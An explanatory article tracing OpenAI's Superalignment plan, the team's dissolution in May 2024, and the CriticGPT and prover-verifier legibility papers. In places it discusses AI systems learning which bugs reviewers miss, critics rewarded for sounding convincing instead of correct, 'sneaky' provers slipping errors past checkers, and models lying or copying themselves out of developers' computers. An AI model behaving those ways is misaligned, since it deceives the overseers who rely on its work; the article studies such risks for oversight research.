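# OpenAI's CriticGPT and Legibility Papers and the End of the Superalignment Team

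## The Superalignment plan and the end of the team in May 2024

Superalignment was an OpenAI research team that worked from July 2023 to May 2024 on ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, planned to build an AI system that would do most of this research. Both resigned in mid-May 2024, and within days OpenAI confirmed that the team no longer existed as a separate unit. Over the next two months, the company published two of the team's projects. One was CriticGPT, a model that points out bugs in code, and the other was a method for training a model to write solutions that are easier to check. Both projects belong to the part of the original plan that concerned how people can judge work too difficult for them to judge alone.

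### Alignment, human feedback and scalable oversight

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend, even when they cannot easily check its work. In 2023 the standard method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers and choose the ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict how highly people would rate an answer. Developers then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly.

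Leike had helped develop RLHF some years earlier. He explained its strengths and limits in two long interviews in the summer of 2023, one with Rob Wiblin, head of research at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and the other, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, with the podcast host Daniel Filan. RLHF had worked far better than he expected. In OpenAI's early tests, people preferred a small language model trained with RLHF to a model about a hundred times larger trained without it.

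RLHF is weak because it depends on what the raters can see. Suppose a company asks a model for a new billing system and receives forty thousand lines of code, which an employee has one afternoon to approve. She can run the program, try a few invoices and read the files that look important, but she cannot read all the code, so her approval mostly reflects whether the program looks right. If developers use approvals like hers as training data, the model may learn to avoid all bugs or only those that reviewers find. Leike stressed to Wiblin that the feedback is consistent with both lessons, and that it could even teach a model which bugs people miss. Factual questions have the same problem, since raters reward false statements they believe and cannot reliably reward true ones they do not know.

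Scalable oversight covers methods that help people judge AI outputs too difficult for them to judge unaided, usually by giving them AI assistance. The simplest version is a critic model, which reads a question and an answer and comments on what is wrong with the answer. In the billing example, the critic might comment that one function charges a customer twice when the connection drops. The employee can check that claim in a few minutes, though she might never have found the fault herself. Leike did not think bad comments would matter much, because the reader could discard them. In an experiment his group published in 2022, model-written critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries.

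Researchers had also proposed more elaborate schemes. In debate, two AI systems argue over a question in front of a human judge. In recursive reward modelling, people use one AI assistant to supervise the training of another on a harder task, then repeat the process. Leike had favourites but wanted to try them all and measure which worked.

Leike told Filan that one way to measure whether assistance helps reviewers when nobody has the right answers is to damage work on purpose. Researchers insert a subtle bug into some code and show a reviewer either the original or the damaged version, chosen at random. They then count how often reviewers find the bug with and without assistance. He also described the discriminator-critique gap. To measure it, researchers train one model to tell sound code from flawed code and ask another, built on the same base model, to describe the flaws in words. If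 the first flags many programs in which the second describes no flaw, the base model holds information about bugs that the critiques leave out.

### The plan of July 2023

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*. Leike and Sutskever wrote in it that a superintelligence, an AI system much smarter than people, could arrive within the decade, and that nobody had a way of controlling one. They said their current techniques, including RLHF, would not scale to superintelligence because people could not reliably supervise it.

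Their goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then to run it with vast amounts of computing power. They divided the work of aligning this first researcher into three stages:

1. Develop a training method. This included scalable oversight, for tasks that people find hard to evaluate, and research on generalisation, which asks how a model behaves on tasks that nobody supervises after people have supervised it on others.
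2. Validate the resulting model, with automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
3. Stress test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and confirming that the techniques detect them.

Leike insisted on keeping the first two stages separate, because a model trained to pass a test will pass it whether or not it is aligned, and developers then learn nothing from the result. For the third stage, he had harmless stand-ins in mind. For example, a model might try to run a particular piece of code that does nothing, without the overseers noticing.

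Leike told Filan that the "automated researcher" would take over one type of task after another, rather than replace one employee after another, and people would concentrate on the tasks that remained. The gains would come late in this process. If people still did a tenth of the work, the same staff could produce about ten times as much research. Automating 99% or 99.9% of the tasks would raise that to a hundred or a thousand times, the range Leike was aiming for.

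Leike divided the tasks into two groups. The first was writing and running machine learning experiments, which the rest of the industry would automate anyway. The second was deciding which experiments would improve oversight, or what to do next after a given paper. This work was specific to alignment, and the team wanted to automate it rather than make AI better at research in general. Leike told Wiblin that capable research models were coming whether or not OpenAI built them, and that the team's job was to make them trustworthy enough to use. He and his colleagues had already tried GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, as a research assistant and had not found it very useful.

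The first automated researcher only had to help align the next generation of models, not a superintelligence. Those models would then help align the generation after them. Leike thought that people might never solve the full problem directly, and that this smaller problem was much more tractable.

The deadline was mid-2027. Leike wanted to know within two years which techniques could align the automated researcher, and to have the researcher mostly finished within three. That left about a year to use it to align superintelligence. He said the schedule would slip if models were not capable enough by then, but the problem would also be less urgent in that case. In a footnote to the announcement, he and Sutskever defined success as convincing the machine learning and safety community, with evidence and arguments, that the problem was solved.

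OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike told both interviewers that this covered the computing power OpenAI already had plus everything it had on order. The compute was for work on the problem, not only for the team, so another group at the company might use much of it to scale up a method the team had invented. Because the amount was fixed, it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company bought more chips. People familiar with the team later told Kahn that the team never received anything close to this amount (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024). The team had about 20 people in July 2023, and Leike did not expect it to pass a hundred within the four years, because AI was to do most of the labour.

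### Why the plan depends on evaluation

Leike told Wiblin that if the automated researcher wrote a paper proposing a new alignment technique, people could read it and still miss its flaws. He noted that fake research by human scientists has sometimes gone undetected for decades. Worse, a misaligned system could recommend techniques that seem sound but give it, or a later system, more power once people adopt them. People reviewing this research would be in much the same position as the employee with the billing system, except that they would be approving the method for controlling future AI. If they cannot tell good alignment research from bad, they have no reliable signal for training the system and no good reason to act on its results.

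Leike answered that evaluating work is easier than producing it, and gave many examples. Choosing a good smartphone is far easier than building one, and a manager can usually tell whether an employee is doing a good job without being able to do the job. Spectators who could not play a match still know who won. Computer scientists study many problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. Peer review takes much less effort than the research under review and, despite its failures, gives a good deal of information. Leike believed the same was true of alignment research, and told Filan that if people only had to evaluate such research, the field would already move faster.

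The examples support the claim that evaluation is easier than generation, but the plan needs evaluation to be reliable as well. A football match has a final score, and the buyer of a bad phone soon finds out, but a technique for aligning a system that does not yet exist can't be checked against a result in advance. Most of the examples also don't involve a producer who is trying to mislead the judge, which was the case that worried Leike most. He conceded much of this, saying that alignment research was not easy to evaluate and that experts disagreed about which directions were promising. He did not want to use their verdicts as a yardstick because they might be wrong. Scalable oversight was supposed to make evaluation reliable enough, but in 2023 nobody had shown that it could do so on research tasks.

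### The doubts put to Leike in 2023

Filan objected to the whole approach. An automated alignment researcher would have to be intelligent and creative, able to plan towards a goal by indirect routes, and very good at thinking about how AI systems go wrong. A system with all of those abilities might already be dangerous. Filan also asked what problems would be left for the system to solve if the team did manage to align it.

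Leike replied that the first part was an empirical question, because nobody could say in which order models would acquire skills as they grew. The team could measure a model's dangerous skills, such as the ability to lie consistently or copy itself out of the company's computers, and compare them with the skills useful for research. He also denied that a model needs long-term goals to be a useful researcher. People could give it small, well-defined tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment or suggesting next steps after a paper, and then combine the results.

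Filan objected that choosing the next step in a project seemed to require a view of the whole project, and that a collection of small tasks seemed hard to reconcile with the aim of automating 99.9% of the research. Leike answered that the model's instructions could include the broader goal, while the training rewarded each step separately. A person would judge whether a proposed direction looked better than the alternatives, without waiting years to see how it turned out. A system trained this way might be less capable than one trained on final results, but Leike could accept that because an internal research tool does not have to compete in a market.

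This reply reduces one risk by relying more on evaluation. The system never learns to pursue a distant outcome, but it does learn to propose directions that look good to the person rating them, which is the same weakness RLHF has. Filan raised a similar concern about critic models. If people reward critiques for sounding convincing, the critic may learn to be convincing instead of correct, and reviewers who rely on it will report more problems that don't exist. Leike called the concern valid and said that resolving it was one of the main tasks of scalable oversight. He proposed measuring the effect by deliberately training a deceptive model and checking whether the oversight methods caught it.

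He said the problem left to solve would be aligning a superintelligence that can do almost anything. That is a broader problem than aligning a roughly human-level system on research tasks, and it would require much greater confidence, perhaps including mathematical guarantees. He did not know what a solution would look like. Rather than start with that problem, he expected the first automated researchers to begin by working out how to align their own successors.

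Wiblin asked whether a model might learn to escape from its developers, or to invent biological weapons, before it could help with alignment. Leike acknowledged the uncertainty but said he was fairly optimistic that a lot of useful work would come first. When Wiblin asked for the best argument against the plan, Leike suggested that automated research might arrive too late to help. He also worried that scalable oversight might not work.

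Leike was still optimistic. He told Filan that he put the chance of some version of the plan succeeding at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier. Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market where the team's chance was only 15%, but Leike noted that this was for success within four years, which is a harder test.

### The end of the team

The team in practice lost one of its leaders, Sutskever, in November 2023. That month OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, after a staff revolt, and Sutskever left the board. According to the people who spoke to Kahn, Sutskever never came back to work and played no part in directing the team after that month. Other safety researchers left in the first months of 2024. *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) named William Saunders, Daniel Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner.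 OpenAI had reportedly fired Aschenbrenner for leaking information.

On Tuesday 14 May 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that Sutskever was leaving and that Jakub Pachocki would succeed him as chief scientist. Sutskever said he was going to work on something personally meaningful and was confident that the company would build safe and beneficial AI. Within hours Leike posted "I resigned". Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* reproduced a post in which he gave his last day as Thursday 16 May. On Friday he explained his reasons publicly and was much more critical of the company than Sutskever had been.

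News about the team came out the same day, 17 May. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit* (2024) described it as "effectively dissolved". OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts, instead of keeping it as a standalone unit, to help the company reach its safety goals. The company also said that the change had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), which would mean it began before either leader announced his departure. Kahn reported a different sequence, in which Leike resigned before OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Both versions may be accurate, if the company had started moving people and projects before it told the whole group.

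Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike on 18 May. They defended the company's record and said it was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. They also called for rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn read this as a shift away from theoretical work on more powerful future models and towards testing the models then in development. The July 2023 plan had focused on those future systems.

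OpenAI dissolved Superalignment as a separate team with its own leaders, one of whom had been the company's chief scientist. It moved the staff to other groups and did not announce an end to alignment research. On 28 May, when it set up a board committee to review safety, OpenAI listed John Schulman, one of its co-founders, as head of alignment science. Axios' *OpenAI adds new safety committee as it begins training next big model* (2024) reported, citing a source familiar with the company's thinking, that Schulman would be responsible for both short-term safety and the longer-term "superalignment" research. The work would be part of the research unit, and OpenAI planned to invest more in it over time.

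People disagree about how much that loss matters. Axios noted that Google and Meta had also broken up or scattered safety teams, and all three companies argued that the work belongs throughout the organisation. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources for safety and a voice in decisions. OpenAI soon lost people under the new arrangement. By late August 2024, according to Fortune (2024), the safety researchers who had left included Schulman himself, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jeffrey Wu, Steven Bills and Collin Burns, who had led the Superalignment team's research on generalisation.

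## How the two papers were made and when they appeared

OpenAI released the CriticGPT paper six weeks, and the legibility paper two months, after the end of the Superalignment team became public. The team's researchers had begun both projects before the break-up and finished them afterwards. OpenAI's announcements don't describe the history of either project, but the papers contain a fair amount of evidence about it in their footnotes, acknowledgements and reference lists, and in one prompt that includes a date.

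### The groups behind the papers

The Superalignment team worked in smaller groups, and each paper came from a different one. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT in a footnote as "a joint work of the superalignment scalable oversight team". Five of the six authors share equal credit, and a list at the end describes their contributions. Michael Pokorny, who publishes as Rai, produced the first promising results and designed the task in which contractors compared critiques. Nat McAleese managed the group and ran many of the early training experiments on small models. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe ran much of the data collection, and Evgenia Nitishinskaya trained the critics. Maja Trębacz devised a search procedure that yields longer critiques and ran the experiments in which people and critics worked together.

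Leike is the sixth author. According to the contribution list, he managed the whole team, gave detailed research advice, and argued for working with code and with "tampered" data, meaning code with bugs that people deliberately inserted. He had described much the same test to Filan in the summer of 2023, so the experiment's central idea goes back at least to the team's first weeks. For the critic itself, McAleese and colleagues named their closest predecessor as the 2022 work on model-written critiques from Leike's group, with William Saunders as first author.

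*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) credits the project to "the Superalignment Games team". Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Yining Chen contributed equally and tossed a coin to decide whose name came first. Both had worked on the Superalignment team's research on generalisation, which OpenAI published in December 2023. Their co-authors were Harri Edwards, Yuri Burda, McAleese and Leike. McAleese and Leike are also authors on the CriticGPT paper. The groups also read each other's work. Nitishinskaya commented on drafts of the legibility paper, and Schulman and Jeffrey Wu commented on both papers.

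### Dates inside the papers

Five dates in the papers help to place the work before or after 17 May, when the news of the team's end came out.

| Date in 2024 | Paper | Where the date appears |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Legibility | The "current date" line in the prompt for the model that writes solutions |
| 8 April | CriticGPT | References to two web pages on other oversight methods |
| 20 May | Legibility | Reference to a 2022 essay by Leike |
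| 29 May | Legibility | Reference to a Wikipedia article on a sorting algorithm |
| 12 June | CriticGPT | Reference to OpenAI's 2022 post on its approach to alignment research |

The February date comes from a line in the prompt that tells the model it is ChatGPT and gives its knowledge cutoff and the current date. The line suggests that someone wrote this version of the prompt in early February, more than three months before the team ended. Researchers can leave such a line unchanged for weeks, so it does not show which day any experiment ran. The prompt already contains the instruction for the "sneaky" role, in which the model tries to slip a subtle error past its checker, so the main idea of the training game was in place by then.

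For CriticGPT, the strongest evidence is the length of the data collection. McAleese and colleagues wrote that it ran "for several months over many iterations of models and model sizes". The paper was released only six weeks after 17 May, so the collection must have started before the team ended. During it, the researchers twice replaced the critic that contractors used to check whether their inserted bugs were hard to find. Contractors tested much of the data against an early version of CriticGPT, so a working critic existed well before the collection finished. The April references also suggest that work began before the team ended. Both concern earlier proposals for scalable oversight, which the researchers would have looked up while writing about related work.

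The later dates show that work on the legibility paper continued after the Superalignment team was disbanded. On Monday 20 May, the first working day after the news, someone on the project consulted Leike's essay on "alignment taxes", meaning what developers give up to make a system aligned. Kirchner and colleagues drew on it for the idea of a "legibility tax", the accuracy a model loses by writing solutions that people can check. On 29 May they looked up the sorting algorithm whose code they adapted for a figure showing how a program can be efficient but almost unreadable. They also cited research that other groups posted in June, so they were still revising the text that month.

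The CriticGPT paper cites a source, checked on 12 June, about the Superalignment team's original purpose. The citation appears in an appendix where McAleese and colleagues explain why they chose to study code. Their first reason is that OpenAI's "mainline plan" for solving alignment involves building an alignment research assistant, which would do a great deal of programming. They describe the plan in the present tense, although OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible for it nearly a month before they checked the source. They may have written the sentence earlier and only checked the link in June, and the description is their own rather than a statement of company policy.

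These dates don't show when the legibility group ran its main study with people. In an earlier pilot, ten contractors judged solutions over about a month. They saw solutions from the earliest rounds of training first, so practice or tiredness may have affected their answers. The main study mixed up the order and collected 15,983 judgements from 75 contractors. At the limit of 45 seconds per judgement, that is about 200 hours of work, or less than three hours per person. The group could have run the study in a few weeks, before or after 17 May.

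### The releases and the events around them

OpenAI was under close public scrutiny when the papers came out. Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that the board's Safety and Security Committee, formed on 28 May, would make recommendations on critical safety decisions for all of the company's projects. On 4 June a group of current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks without retaliation. Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both left OpenAI earlier that year, signed it.

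Two days later OpenAI published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, from a third part of the dissolved team. In it, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) presented a method for breaking down GPT-4's internal activity into 16 million patterns that they hoped people could interpret. They credited the work to "the Superalignment Interpretability team". This research belonged to the second stage of the July 2023 plan, which included looking for signs of trouble inside a model. The paper lists Sutskever and Leike as authors without noting that they had left. An outside reader, Willison (2024), pointed out the same day in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* that both men had left OpenAI within the past month. OpenAI thanked them in its announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), but did not mention the team.

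Three weeks later, on 27 June, OpenAI published *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), about CriticGPT. The CriticGPT paper appeared on the preprint site arXiv the next day. OpenAI published *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) on 17 July. The legibility paper reached arXiv on 18 July, and a revised version followed on 1 August. OpenAI had now published research from three groups within the disbanded Superalignment team in six weeks.

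### Who had left by then

In the CriticGPT paper, only Leike's name has the note "Work done while at OpenAI". In the 1 August version of the legibility paper, Leike, Edwards and Burda, half of the six authors, have the same note. The note doesn't say when they left, so it shows only that Edwards and Burda had gone by the time of that revision.

In their acknowledgements, McAleese and colleagues first thanked Leike and Sutskever "for their vision of superalignment". They also thanked Burns, Wu, Schulman and Dan Mossing for detailed comments, and Barret Zoph "for support at the end of the project". Zoph led OpenAI's work on post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant such as ChatGPT. His help fits the company's statement that it was moving the team's work into its other research groups, but it is weak evidence for it. McAleese and colleagues did not say what kind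 of support he gave, and they had already been using the post-training group's software.

More of the people involved in the papers left OpenAI over the summer, including Kirchner, Burns, Wu and Schulman. By 26 August, when Goldman's article appeared, four of the legibility paper's six authors had left, along with three of the four people who had commented on CriticGPT. Wu had also been a core contributor to the interpretability paper. Schulman joined OpenAI's rival Anthropic, as Leike had done, according to Fortune (2024). Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Goldman that only about 16 people at OpenAI were still working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), down from about 30. OpenAI uses the term AGI for systems that can do most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo's estimate covered more people than the Superalignment team alone.

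### Finishing old projects and starting new ones

The dates show that the research was well advanced before OpenAI was criticised in May, so it was not a response to that criticism. The company did not suppress the work either. It gave the remaining researchers the time and support to finish three papers, and it publicised each one. It also let them keep the dissolved team's name in the footnotes and, in the CriticGPT paper, praise the vision of a man who had just publicly criticised the company.

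That fits poorly with another of Kokotajlo's claims. He told Goldman that there had been a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was proud of its safety record and thought rigorous debate about risks was crucial. The three papers don't refute Kokotajlo, because he complained about limits on research into risks, and these papers mostly offer methods for reducing them. But they do show that any such pressure did not block the team's technical work, even when it included blunt statements. McAleese and colleagues wrote, for example, that language models had already passed the point at which typical people can consistently evaluate their output without help.

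The releases don't show whether OpenAI was still starting projects of this kind. By mid-May the company had already paid for much of the CriticGPT data and for months of its researchers' time. Letting them write up the results cost little compared with that, and far less than committing people and computing power to a new project would have. The legibility project took more than five months to get from the February prompt to publication, and probably longer from the first idea. If OpenAI had stopped all new work on scalable oversight on the day it dissolved the team, the same papers could still have appeared that summer, and the gap would have become visible only around the end of the year or later.

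Two pieces of evidence from the period suggest that some work continued. In its June announcement, OpenAI said it was beginning to build critics like CriticGPT into its process for collecting human ratings, though this was a plan to use a method the team had already developed. Despite his criticism, Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of the remaining staff had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, but he had left in April and did not name any of the projects.

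## CriticGPT: a model trained to find bugs in code

CriticGPT builds on an earlier OpenAI experiment with summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise short summaries by imitating human-written critiques. They then had people write summaries that each contained a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Reviewers working alone found the flaw 27% of the time, and reviewers who could see eight model-written critiques found it 45% of the time. But the task was easy. OpenAI acknowledged in *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) that people understood it well and needed only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary.

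McAleese and colleagues worked on code instead of summaries and trained their critic with RLHF instead of imitation. The critic, a model from the GPT-4 family, quotes passages from an answer to a programming question and comments on each one. Nearly all the questions and answers came from the data OpenAI was collecting to train ChatGPT. The researchers kept answers in which at least half the lines were Python and took the largest block of code from each. The text lengths they report imply about 13,000 answers and 45,000 model-written critiques in the training set. An average answer was a few dozen lines of code, or 300 to 400 tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

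### How contractors planted the bugs

Most of the training data began with contractors inserting subtle bugs into model-written programs. The contractors then wrote an explanation of each bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code.

The researchers wanted bugs that a critic model could not easily find, so they gave contractors access to one and asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three tries. This removes most of the obvious bugs. A bug that a critic catches 90% of the time has only about a 27% chance of being missed at least once in three tries, compared with about 88% for a bug it catches half the time. The researchers did not enforce the rule strictly, but the bugs still became noticeably harder for both the critics and the researchers to find.

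The same contractor then compared four critiques of the damaged program. Models had written three of them, and the fourth consisted of the contractor's own bug descriptions. For each critique, the contractor answered these questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

- Did it point out the planted bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problem?
- Did it contain a nitpick, meaning a trivial complaint?
- Did it contain a fake problem, which the paper also calls a "hallucinated bug"?
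- How concise was it?
- How good was it overall, compared with the others?

Contractors tended to rate their own descriptions more highly than other people did, though they occasionally found a model's critique more helpful. When the researchers later used such ratings to evaluate the critics, they made sure that nobody rated their own work.

### Why the researchers tampered with code

McAleese and colleagues gave several reasons for not relying on ChatGPT's own mistakes as training data. Many of its answers contain no serious bug, so critiques of them teach a critic little. When there is a bug, contractors may not notice it, and then they cannot mark down a critique for missing it. They may also struggle to verify an obscure claim, or prefer a critique for its style. With a planted bug, contractors know one thing that a good critique should mention.

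When two contractors compared the same pair of critiques of an ordinary low-rated answer, they often disagreed about which was better. They agreed considerably more often when the code contained a planted bug and they could read a description of it. They agreed most often on the narrow question of whether a critique had mentioned that bug.

The researchers also trained critics without any tampered code. These did much worse at finding both planted and natural bugs, according to ratings by GPT-4 instead of the contractors. McAleese and colleagues suspected that inconsistent human rankings had produced a worse reward model.

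Tampering partly addresses Filan's concern that a critic might learn to be convincing instead of correct. A contractor who knows where the bug is will notice if a fluent critique leaves it out. But the contractor has to judge the critic's other comments without a known answer to check them against, so the critic can still be rewarded for a false claim that sounds plausible.

Planted bugs would be of little use if models could recognise them by a giveaway in the edited code. To check for one, the researchers trained classifiers to tell tampered programs from untampered ones. Small classifiers performed poorly, and performance improved steadily with size, which suggests there was no simple giveaway.

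The researchers also used the classifiers to look for the discriminator-critique gap, which Leike had described to Filan. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues had found that their models were better at recognising flawed summaries than at explaining the flaws, and that the gap did not shrink in larger models. The comparison was less clear for code. McAleese and colleagues examined the 10% of cases in which their largest classifier was most confidently wrong, and found that critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. They concluded that this kind of classifier was not a good measure of what a model knows, and left studying the gap to later work.

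### From rankings to a trained critic

The researchers next trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall rankings. They used all their critique comparisons and as much of ChatGPT's ordinary preference data as their computing budget allowed. The rankings reflected contractors' general opinion of each critique, not only whether it mentioned the planted bug, so anything that influenced that opinion, including style, could affect the reward model.

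They then trained the critic to score well with the reward model, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The critic writes a batch of critiques, and the reward model scores them. For each token, the algorithm estimates how much better or worse the result was than expected, called the advantage. It then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

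Large changes are risky, because the scores apply to critiques that the model wrote before the change. A model that moves too far from its earlier version can suddenly get much worse. PPO therefore limits how much the algorithm can gain by changing any one probability. If r is the new probability of a token divided by its old probability, and A is its advantage, the algorithm tries to maximise the average value of

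min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function replaces any r below 1 − ε or above 1 + ε with the nearer limit. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a guide for students, gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the critic originally chose a token with probability 0.30. If the advantage is positive, raising the probability above 0.36 brings no further gain, and if the advantage is negative, neither does lowering it below 0.24. The updated critic then writes a new batch, and the process starts again.

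Many small steps can still take a model far from where it started, and it may end up exploiting the reward model's mistakes. OpenAI researchers therefore penalized InstructGPT, the model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), for moving away from the model they had started with. McAleese and colleagues kept their method close to the one OpenAI used for ChatGPT. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model, but OpenAI used less computing power to train CriticGPT after that.

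Saunders and colleagues noted that their models, which were trained by imitation, were unlikely to write a critique that no contractor would have written. With RLHF, contractors only have to recognise the best of several critiques, so a critic can learn to write better ones than they could. Leike's argument that evaluation is easier than generation therefore applies to training the critic itself.

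### The "/safedir" example

McAleese and colleagues illustrated CriticGPT with a task from *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, a study of programmers by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022). The task is to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses access to anything outside a directory called "/safedir". Only 12% of the 33 participants who could use an AI assistant wrote a secure solution, compared with 29% of the 14 who worked without one.

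ChatGPT's answer converted the path to an absolute one with the function `abspath` and then checked whether the result started with "/safedir". This stops the simplest attack. The path "/safedir/../etc/passwd" uses two dots to climb out of the directory, but `abspath` turns it into "/etc/passwd", which fails the check. Two other attacks still work:

- **A similar name.** The path "/safedir_private/keys.txt" starts with the characters "/safedir", so it passes the check even though it belongs to a different directory.
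- **A symbolic link.** This is a file that points to another location. If "/safedir/notes" is a link to "/etc/passwd", its path passes the check, and the function then opens the password file.

CriticGPT quoted the line with the check, called it insecure and mentioned both attacks. It recommended another function, `commonpath`, "or a more robust method". `commonpath` compares whole directory names instead of single characters, so it distinguishes "/safedir" from "/safedir_private". The suggestion does not solve the problem with links, however, because it applies `commonpath` to the path that `abspath` produced. According to the documentation for Python's *os.path*, `abspath` only tidies the text of a path, and finding where a link leads requires `realpath`. A developer who copied the suggestion would fix only one of the two vulnerabilities that the comment had correctly described.

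Experienced programmers make the same mistake. Kaiser's bug report *Docs* showed that sample code in the security guidelines of OpenStack, a cloud software project, could let someone read files in "/home/admin" when only "/home/ad" was allowed. The corrected version, in OpenStack's *Restrict path access to prevent path traversal*, calls `realpath` and then `commonpath`.

CriticGPT also made weaker comments on the same answer. One was that the function opened files only for reading, which could create security vulnerabilities. Another was that printing an error message could reveal sensitive details. McAleese and colleagues said that CriticGPT had overstated the severity of these issues. A reviewer with this critique would learn about a real security hole but would also have to decide how seriously to take the other comments.

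In their second example, a participant in the earlier study had written an encryption function that threw away the authentication tag, a short code that lets the recipient detect whether anyone has altered the message. Perry and colleagues counted that as a security mistake, and CriticGPT caught it. But at least one of CriticGPT's comments on the same short program described a bug that did not exist.

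### Searching for longer critiques

Training with PPO had made the critic cautious. It raised fewer false alarms than ChatGPT, but on natural bugs it could also miss more real problems. McAleese and colleagues attributed this partly to the caution and partly to the smaller amount of computing power they had used for training. To get fuller critiques without retraining the model, they developed a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. It works as follows:

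1. The program starts a critique with the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to pick out a passage of code. The critic completes this beginning in four different ways.
2. The reward model scores the four critiques, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the ending of each and adds another opening marker, so the critic has to quote and discuss something else. It again samples four continuations of each, which makes eight new critiques.
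4. The program keeps the best two again and repeats the process until it has completed four rounds.

The first round produces four critiques and each of the other three produces eight, so there are 4 × [2 × (4 − 1) + 1] = 28 candidates. The program then chooses the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlights

A highlight is a quoted passage with a comment. Suppose a critique with two highlights has a reward score of 1.0 and one with five highlights has a score of 0.4. With a modifier of 0.1 per highlight, their totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the critique with two highlights ranks higher. With a modifier of 0.3, their totals are 1.6 and 1.9, so the critique with five ranks higher. A higher modifier thus favours critiques that mention more possible problems, even if the reward model scores them somewhat lower.

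Longer critiques catch more bugs but also contain more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues compared this to the trade-off between recall, the share of real problems that a critic finds, and precision, the share of its claims that are true. They tried four values of the modifier, which gave critiques with an average of two, three, four or five highlights. Unless they noted otherwise, their results for CriticGPT used the setting that averaged four.

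The search also made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but they were still less precise than CriticGPT's. A company using CriticGPT could choose its own balance between comprehensiveness and precision by changing one number. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training. Finding out was too expensive, because they would have had to collect a separate set of human ratings for every setting and train a model on each set.

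### How CriticGPT compared with human reviewers

The researchers tested the critics on planted and natural bugs. Contractors had inserted the planted bugs, and the researchers had kept them out of training. The natural bugs came from ChatGPT answers that a contractor had already rated poorly, with a clear explanation of what was wrong. Planted bugs were more severe on average and harder to find, but they resembled the critic's training data. The natural bugs were real model errors, but only ones that a person had been able to catch.

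Contractors wrote the human critiques used in the comparison. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each task. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, and they declined 4% of them. In another condition, they started from a critique by CriticGPT and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. They often deleted comments but added new ones less often.

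Other contractors then rated the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. They could read the original description of the bug while rating. The table shows how often they preferred one critique to another.

| Type of bug | Preferred critique | Alternative | Preference rate | 69% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Model | Contractor | over 80% | not given |
| Natural | CriticGPT | Contractor | 62.8% | 60.5 to 65.1 |
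| Natural | Contractor with CriticGPT | Contractor | 60.4% | 58.0 to 62.8 |
| Natural | CriticGPT | ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6 to 65.8 |

McAleese and colleagues also expressed preferences as Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players. If two critics have scores R_A and R_B, the chance that a contractor prefers A's critique is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), with a tie counting as half a win. The 60.4% preference rate for assisted contractors corresponds to a lead of about 73 points, and a rate of 80% would correspond to about 240.

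The 69% intervals are narrower than the 95% intervals researchers more often report. For assisted contractors, a 95% interval would run from about 56% to 65%, so the advantage is modest but unlikely to be due to chance.

Contractors using CriticGPT outperformed unassisted contractors, but by no more than CriticGPT did on its own. Their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, although both were much more comprehensive than those of unassisted contractors. The contractors using CriticGPT contributed mainly by removing bad comments. Their critiques contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than CriticGPT's, though still more than those of unassisted contractors. At a given level of comprehensiveness, they made fewer false claims than CriticGPT did at any setting of the length modifier.

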